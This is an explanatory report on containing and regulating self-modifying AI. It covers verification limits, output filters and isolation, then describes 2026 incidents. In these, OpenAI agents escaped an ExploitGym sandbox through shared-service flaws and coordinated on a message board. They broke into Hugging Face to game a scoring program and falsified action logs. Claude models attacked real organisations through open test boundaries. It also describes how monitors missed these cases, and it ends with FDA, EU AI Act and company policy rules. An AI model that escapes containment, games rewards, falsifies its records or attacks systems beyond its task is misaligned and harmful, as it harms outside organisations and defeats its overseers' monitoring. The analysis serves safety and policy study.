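| Rule | Can it eventually confirm every violation? | Can it eventually confirm every program that complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
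| Follow any of these rules for the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but some programs take about T steps to check |

The rule about secrets matters most for a box meant to keep information in. To test it, the gatekeeper runs the program twice with different secrets and compares what the two runs publish. If one run publishes a value and the other publishes nothing, the second may have stopped or may just be slow, and no finite wait can always distinguish the two. A time limit solves this problem only by ignoring whatever happens afterward.

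Adding more rules helps but does not close the gap. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound list of permitted programs that takes n bits to write down omits some acceptable program of about n bits. But the gatekeeper need not classify every program. Its list only has to include every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It can turn away the Goldbach program and admit an ordinary one that comes with a proof. When Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and some designed to defeat the gatekeeper, he found the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". That is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for a self-modifying system that keeps changing its programs until one passes.

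**Checking each output.** Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest building systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary system afterwards. Their simplest design has a filter. Let J(i, o) be a function that returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input i, and let o⁺ be a safe default, such as a refusal. The system returns

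    o     if J(i, o) = 1
    o⁺    otherwise

Every answer that leaves the system is then acceptable according to J, so nobody has to predict the model's output for every possible input. That would mean checking 2ᴸ cases for an input of L bits, or more than 10³⁰ for just 100 bits.

The filter works only if the model finishes, because J can only be applied to a completed answer. A standard neural network always completes a single pass, but an agent that runs one in a loop may never stop, so Melo and colleagues propose a fixed limit on the number of steps. They also recognise that defining J is the hard part. It is easy to write a function that identifies acceptable refunds, but hard to write one that identifies every harmful drug design.

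For a self-modifying system, the filter has an advantage over a proof about the model, because the proof covers only the version that someone examined, while the filter checks every output, whichever version produced it. The system must not be able to change the filter, however. Outputs that J accepts individually could also cause harm together, so the guarantee covers single answers and may not extend to an agent's work as a whole.

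**Physical isolation.** An air gap does not depend on predicting what a program will do. A sealed computer keeps HaltHarm from acting on the outside world whether or not T ever stops. The proof's second step itself assumes that a program running in isolation cannot hurt anyone, so the theorem gives no reason to think that physical containment will fail. The theorem becomes relevant when operators want to use a program to decide which outputs to let through.

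Alfonseca and colleagues recognise some of these limits. They note that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and that approximate checkers could have a low error rate. They doubt that this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligent machine. That doubt may be justified, but it rests on how capable and unfamiliar the machine would be, which the theorem doesn't address.

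### Flaws in the isolation itself

People build and maintain every containment system, and they make mistakes. A sandbox may contain a programming error, someone may leave a connection open for convenience, and an air-gapped computer still needs repairs and new data. Booth quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who says the company tries to fix each weakness but cannot anticipate everything "a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a group that advocates preparing for human-level AI, supports stronger containment but thinks people should also prepare in case even the best practices aren't good enough.

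Self-improvement makes this objection stronger, because the system gets better at finding flaws while the box stays the same. Suppose a box has a 0.1% chance of failing in its first month. If the monthly risk stays constant, the chance of at least one failure in two years is about 2%. If the system's improvements double that risk every four months, to 3.2% in the last four, the two-year chance is about 22%. An agent may find a flaw without wanting to escape, while looking for a shortcut in its task, and any motive to protect its goals or gain resources would add to the risk.

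Operators can use several layers of containment so that a single fault doesn't let the system escape. They can also add tripwires, such as an attractive but forbidden file that triggers a shutdown if the system tries to open it. Both measures work better if the layers have different designs and the system can't edit the layers or the tripwires. Operators can also limit how much the system changes, for instance by resetting its memory at intervals, which Bloom and Multicore list among the proposed methods. The system would then lose whatever it had learned about its containment, along with much of the benefit of learning.

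*Superintelligence 13* quotes a review by the science writer Brian Clegg, who asks why people couldn't simply cut off the electricity, if necessary by shutting down a power station. This would work if someone noticed the problem and the system existed in only one place. Even imperfect containment helps keep it in one place, which makes an off switch more useful.

These measures are most convincing for systems near or somewhat above human ability. Chalmers thought that confining a system far beyond that level was almost certainly impossible, and *On Controllability of AI* reports this as the general consensus among researchers. The view is untested, since the people who formed it had no such system to test. *Superintelligence 13* compares boxing, stunting and tripwires to slowing down AI research, because they give people time to find a better solution but don't provide one. It adds that this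 may be too pessimistic, since a contained system could still do useful work, including helping people reach a safer situation.

How much time containment gives depends partly on how fast the system is allowed to improve. An operator could freeze the system's code and weights while people test the containment, then permit a small change and test again. The testers would need to be at least as good as the system at finding flaws. Otherwise, passing a test would be weak evidence that the next version was still contained.

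## What the containment failures of 2026 show

OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox in July 2026 through flaws that OpenAI's testing had missed. The agents reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on a test. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had attacked real organisations during tests, but in those tests someone had left open the boundary around the test environment.

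### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well an agent can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent is told about a weakness in a program and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the sandboxes shared one service, which agents could use to download software packages.

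OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of what happened to a research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the agents' tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These tasks made up 93% of those that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved before. The agents rarely gave up. As they tried more unusual approaches, some discovered that they could leave messages for other agents in a service they shared. They also found previously unknown flaws in the service that let them reach the internet.

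Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' messages and records. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

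The agents' reason for attacking was mistaken. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scoring program would check their records and reject any flag obtained improperly. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this program. OpenAI was not using such a program, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online, but the attack was reward hacking on either account.

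The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded private code and data. Some of the private data ended up in a public dataset. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Other agents later took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company found no effect on its customers' data.

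OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, as the dates in OpenAI's technical report show:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message asking other agents for help |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but advise that the run need not stop |
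| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the shared service. They rebuild it, which also erases the messages |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the break-in |

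Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see its significance. Monitoring had detected the problem by late June, but an alert helps only if the people who receive it recognise the danger and have the authority to stop the run.

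### How much the setting mattered

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous cyberattacks. It also left out the detailed instructions and scaffold that its products use, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI already monitored agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests.

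After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task. OpenAI found that the rate of these attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and instructions used in production. Neither changes the model's weights, so this is good evidence that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the software and instructions around it.

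OpenAI's technical report calls the experiments preliminary and says only that the rate "can" fall that far, which may describe only the best case. OpenAI does not name the model it tested. It stopped all use of the main research model on 25 July, so it may have tested a different one. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the scaffold together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

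Even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the escape, because there were so many agents. Suppose that 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of breaking out, independently of one another. It is then practically certain that at least one will. If the chance for each agent falls to 0.01%, the chance that at least one breaks out is still

    1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In July, agents used the message board to share what they had found, so one agent's success could help many others. Better instructions might still have limited the damage, since far fewer agents would probably have joined in.

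OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so the June version might have caught less. The staff who saw the June alert also let the run continue.

### How much the models mattered

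Reduced safeguards explain only part of what happened. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, and the agents combined several previously unknown flaws to get around the block. A less capable or less persistent model would probably have just failed the test.

Training had also made the research model more likely to look for such flaws. OpenAI reviewed the model's training records and found agents that had earned rewards by going outside their tasks. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time.

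These rewards made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Unauthorised communication stayed about as common overall, but the most serious kind, such as sharing data with agents on other tasks, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of legitimate training in which agents work together through an approved tool.

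Many agents recognised that the attack was wrong. One described it in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused over similar doubts, then continued after a third agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents on the message board during the main phase of the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in. The refusals show that the setting did not force every agent to join, but the other agents' influence was strong.

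Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July. The causes in training were outside their scope, so the evidence about training and the hundredfold result both come from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the records. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

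Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more direct test of the effect of training. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks on which it could score well by cheating. They then put it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, in which another AI model simulated the computer systems. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far.

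Since the simulations were the same, the difference between the two versions of the model must come from their training. However, the researchers had deliberately concentrated the flawed tasks, and behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real systems. Changing the setting in OpenAI's experiment and changing the model in Anthropic's both had large effects, so it would be a mistake to blame only the setting or only the model for what happened in July.

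### Whether the agents modified themselves

Neither investigation found that the agents had changed their own weights or built a successor. OpenAI changed the weights through reinforcement learning, which is a borderline case of self-modification. Nobody at OpenAI meant to reward break-ins, and a better check on which behavior earned rewards might have caught the problem before testing began.

The messages that agents left for one another are closer to self-modification. They served as a shared memory that the agents wrote without human approval. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that concluded after several hours that its task was impossible. When a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, the first sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent then organised hundreds of others. The notes changed the new agent's behaviour, although neither agent's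 weights had changed.

This shared memory made the group more capable than any single member. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. OpenAI also found that on 19 July, agents running a different research model discovered material left from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service.

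Agents also changed their tools and scaffold, writing programs to share files and reach the internet. Some replaced part of the software that carried out their actions, so that the record could show one action while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in about 7% of the records they examined. All of these entries were small tests, and the agents said they aimed to deceive the scoring program, not people.

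OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors ultimately read. That is hard to reconcile with the altered records that Wijk and colleagues found, unless the two accounts describe different logs. Even if the record of the agents' actions was false, a monitor could have read the agents' reasoning, which they made little effort to hide.

The shared notes and the training may also have reinforced each other. OpenAI reports that the research model was in training while the first message board existed. If agents earned rewards with help from the board, training would have made them more likely to look for one again. OpenAI erased the messages in early July, but anything the model had learned this way stayed in its weights. Agents set up a new board by a different method within days. OpenAI has not shown how much this effect contributed,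 but the possibility is a reason to doubt that clearing an agent's memory is enough to stop such behavior if the model has been training in the meantime. OpenAI later locked away the weights of the whole family of models and stopped using models derived from the main one.

### Boundaries left open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, and a wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

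All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break through anything. The consequences differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. It used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
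- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", reasoning that Claude had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it concluded that the models were more at fault than it had thought, because they had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to risk harm to finish their tasks.

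The revised judgement rests partly on an experiment. Researchers returned to points in the record of the Mythos 5 incident, edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real, and let the model continue. It was more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the repeats.

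Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. That is compatible with its criticism of the models, since either proper isolation or a more careful model could have prevented the harm. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their result is weak evidence of how they would treat real systems.

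These cases also show that containment failures can cause harm without self-modification. In each run, a single copy of Claude worked on its assigned task for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination with other agents and no attempt to conceal evidence.

Other tests failed in similar ways. Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system after a testing company set up the test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

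| Who ran or commissioned the test | State of the boundary | A suitable precaution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed, with unknown flaws | Several independent barriers, so that one flaw is not enough |
| Anthropic and Meta | Open by mistake | Checking the connection before every test |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | Clear limits, and a monitor that can stop the run |

An agent that breaks through a closed boundary shows more skill than one that uses an open connection, and it is harder to argue that the agent misunderstood its limits. But an open boundary does not excuse the model, as Anthropic's change of mind about Mythos 5 illustrates. An open boundary can also show how a model behaves when no technical barrier stops it.

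In October, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

### Disconnecting from the live internet

OpenAI had already slowed its work by then. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and says its largest planned training run remained on hold. The reasons included the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, its next model, might have a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading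 developer slowing a model specifically because of such concerns.

OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. Such a rule might have stopped the run in June, when staff understood roughly what the agents were doing but let them continue. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

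Anthropic paused many of its tests and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts. It now asks its testing partners to confirm that each task has a solution, and to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that the model has no access. A false claim of that kind had helped Claude conclude that real systems were simulated. Before a test begins, the partners should have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.

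Anthropic had taken some precautions in training before the summer. In February, the company noticed signs of reward hacking in a model and discarded three days of its training. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that these flaws contributed to the incidents.

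Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also fail when the model reasons its way to a false conclusion. When Anthropic ran some of its new reasoning monitors on the incident records, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's false conclusion that its environment was simulated. A separate set of monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. Reading an agent's reasoning works well when the agent describes its actions accurately, as many of OpenAI's agents did.

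In October, both companies went further. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI ended internet access for its most advanced models during training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, describes OpenAI's decision as a response to a series of incidents. These models now train on a stored copy of web pages, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*.

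An agent can read a stored page but cannot log in to the real site or send anything to it. This protection is weaker than an air gap because it depends on the service that supplies the pages. OpenAI's earlier web cache could also reach live sites, and OpenAI found that agents had used it to post files to Hugging Face in May. The July escape likewise began with a service that was only supposed to supply software packages. OpenAI has since had its agents test the new barriers, and Constantin reports that they found holes. A more capable model may find others that these agents missed.

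## How laws and company policies treat systems that change

OpenAI and Anthropic took their models off the live internet, although no law required it. The rules that do cover changing systems are of two kinds, which correspond roughly to the two sides of the argument about self-modification. Some regulate a use, such as monitoring patients or ranking job applicants, and require a new review when an update could make that use unsafe. Others apply once a model reaches a certain level of ability, however it is used.

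### Medical devices that change within a plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for a stated use. A maker that changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply again. This is awkward for AI software that the maker wants to retrain every few months, so in 2022 Congress created an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that once the agency has reviewed both, the maker can make the changes described in the plan without new applications.

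A plan has three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
- The **modification protocol** sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them. FDA divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks.

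Consider a made-up device that tracks the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of patients in intensive care, and alerts nurses when someone is becoming unstable. When the FDA authorises it, it detects 90% of these episodes and gives 12 false alarms per 100 hours. The maker wants fewer false alarms, because nurses start to ignore a device that is often wrong. Its plan allows retraining on records from more hospitals, with the same measurements and the same kinds of patients. An update then goes as follows:

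1. The maker collects new records and sets some aside for testing.
2. It retrains the software on the rest.
3. It tests the new version on the reserved records. To pass, the software must still detect at least 90% of episodes overall and 88% in every age group, with fewer false alarms than the original.
4. If the new version passes, the maker releases it, tells hospitals what has changed and keeps the old version in case it has to go back.

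Suppose the retrained software detects 91% of episodes overall and gives only 8 false alarms per 100 hours, but detects just 84% of episodes in patients over 80. The maker can't release it under the plan, although it is better on average. The age-group test reflects the aim in FDA (2024), an earlier version of the guidance, that a device should stay safe and effective for all its intended patient groups.

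The fixed minimum of 90% also limits gradual decline. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the version before it, ten updates could lower the detection rate to 80% without any of them failing.

If the retrained software can also predict a crisis an hour ahead, and the maker wants to sell it for that purpose, the maker needs to file a new application. Healthcare Dive reports that changes must match the authorised plan and stay within the device's intended use. The FDA has authorised such plans through all three of its main approval routes, including the one for the highest-risk devices.

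The guidance allows automatic software updates, so a device could in principle modify itself under such a plan, but the maker must specify the kind of change in advance. A device that chose its own training records within set limits might qualify, but an agent that invents new tools would not, because nobody could describe the tools beforehand. The system works because people already know what a good update looks like and how to test for it, which is easier for an alarm than for a general-purpose assistant.

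### High-risk systems that keep learning in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for a wider range of uses. It classes some uses as high-risk, including hiring, access to credit and safety functions in products such as lifts. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must check that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The Act calls this check a conformity assessment.

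The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that could require reassessment. It exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes in advance and assessed them at the start. Recitals only guide interpretation, but Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, makes the exemption binding and requires the provider to include these changes in the technical documentation.

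A hiring system that learns from recruiters' decisions shows where the line falls:

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Each week the system adjusts how much weight it gives to experience, within limits that the provider set and tested | No new assessment |
| The system writes a tool that reads applicants' social media profiles | New assessment if the tool affects compliance, because nobody planned it |
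| An employer starts to use the rankings to decide whom to promote | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |

Cases are harder when several AI systems work together or a general-purpose system gains new abilities. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, includes case studies of both, one on a medical device used with other AI systems and one on a general-purpose system that gains the abilities of an agent.

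Article 15 of the Act also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. If the hiring system favours graduates of one university, recruiters may hire more of them, and learning from those decisions may then reinforce the system's bias.

Much depends on whether the provider notices a change. For most hiring systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. If the system writes a new tool, the provider has to find it before anyone can decide whether it is a substantial modification. The Act helps by requiring high-risk systems to keep logs and providers to monitor the systems after sale, but somebody has to read the logs for them to be useful.

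The list of high-risk uses also has gaps. The customer-service agent that learned to give away refunds probably would not count as high-risk, so these rules would not apply to it however much it changed.

Most of these duties do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

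### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025.

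Here the rules depend on the model itself, regardless of how it is used. The Act's recitals mention models that copy themselves or train other models as possible sources of systemic risk. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, companies should also consider whether a model can improve itself, change the environment it runs in, automate AI research or reason about its own implementation. The code lists this last ability, self-reference, as one possible source of a loss of control.

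The amount of computation is easy to measure but is a crude guide to danger. It would not reflect improvements to a scaffold, such as those made by the Darwin Gödel Machine, which more than doubled a coding agent's score without training the model. A developer subject to the code would still have to consider the improved agent when reassessing the model's risks.

The Act is also weak on internal use, because it generally excludes research and development before a system reaches the market. Another recital exempts a company's own model from the duties for general-purpose models if the company uses it only internally, the use is not essential to a product or service for others, and it does not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether an internal research model that helps build next year's product meets this test. A company must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a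 model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before release, but it is much less certain that the main duties apply before a model is on the market.

### What the companies count as self-improvement

Company policies come closer to regulating self-modification as an ability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The first two rows below describe OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

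| Company | AI greatly speeds up research | AI can take over research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": the model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
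| Anthropic | Progress is twice as fast, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost |

The companies would respond differently. OpenAI's framework calls for stronger security at the "High" level, and for a halt to further development at the "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind reviews the safety case before a model's release and, for its research thresholds, before large-scale internal use. The internal review is important because a model can speed up research without being on sale.

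Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the most detail on how to measure the speed-up. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make training 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. Twice the rate of progress means two such years in one, or

    9 × 9 = 81

times, not 18. This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity.

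The rule covers a doubling in the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects. The faster rate must be double what the company would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, is responsible for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

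### Anthropic reaches its threshold

That last provision soon mattered. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the documents that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its expectations for future models and the overall pace of its work, not on its observations of current models.

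A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the report covers a single model, while the later statement is about the direction of the company's research.

One good reason to act on expectations is that a benchmark measures a finished model, so by the time scores show faster progress, the research behind it is months old. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but could not publish most of its best evidence because Anthropic redacted it. Zinner notes that the filing also leaves out which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects and when.

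Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans ambitious research on security, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. An outside reviewer must also examine any risk report that covers such a model if Anthropic redacts important parts of the public version. The reviewer receives an almost complete copy and publishes its own assessment. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

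The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. A developer would need a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that even a malicious employee with full access could not use them to cause one. Since AI systems might have done much of the analysis, the developer would also have to consider whether they had manipulated the evidence. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a company that stopped alone might leave less careful rivals in the lead. But it promises to delay development if necessary when it is clearly ahead and no competitor is about to catch up.

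This is a change from Anthropic's earlier policy, under which it would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company had hoped its thresholds would also help persuade other developers and governments to act.

Another threshold in the same policy depends on how an AI system is deployed as well as what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough to carry out sabotage. An identical model without that access would not meet the threshold. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successor is trained or alter the evidence about whether it is safe.

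### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. The group included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This also applies to AI systems building new systems of similar or greater ability.

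This rule comes closest of all these to treating self-modification as dangerous in itself. It makes no exception for sandboxes, harmless tasks or weak models. But it permits self-improvement that people approve and help with, so it regulates the lack of a human check as much as the ability to self-improve.

The red line's effect depends on what counts as approval. If people must approve each change, the Darwin Gödel Machine crossed the line at least 80 times, although it ran in a sandbox and solved practice problems. If approving the whole experiment is enough, a company could approve a year of automated research with one signature. Anthropic's use of Claude would probably comply on either reading as long as engineers direct and review the work, even though it affects far more capable models. Tired reviewers who approve everything would also satisfy the red line.

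The statement has no legal force. The scientists recommended that governments require developers to register large models and training runs, and that developers show their systems would not cross the lines.

### Reporting incidents

Incident-reporting laws take effect after something has gone wrong. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers whose models used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of incident count:

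- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or damages property at a cost of over $1 billion
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft, alteration or unauthorised use of a model's weights that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour

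The July break-in at Hugging Face would be hard to fit into this list. There were no reported injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. Only the last item might apply, because some agents falsified records, but they were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to hide their reasoning. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the law required a report.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, and it uses the same $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage. The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, including a single death or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

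Self-modification often causes harm more slowly than any of these laws are designed to handle. If an agent's refusal rate falls from 99% to 54% over three rounds of ordinary work, the drop doesn't count as an incident, so its developer would have nothing to report until somebody got hurt. A law that required reports of near misses, such as an agent disabling a monitor without causing harm, would catch more of these cases. Regulators would also receive many trivial reports, since small failures like these are common in testing.

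California's law does cover internal use, though mainly through disclosure requirements. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments. They don't need the state's approval before using a model to help develop the next one.

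### Waiting periods and other proposals

In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined five principles for a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, control over the general pace of development, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

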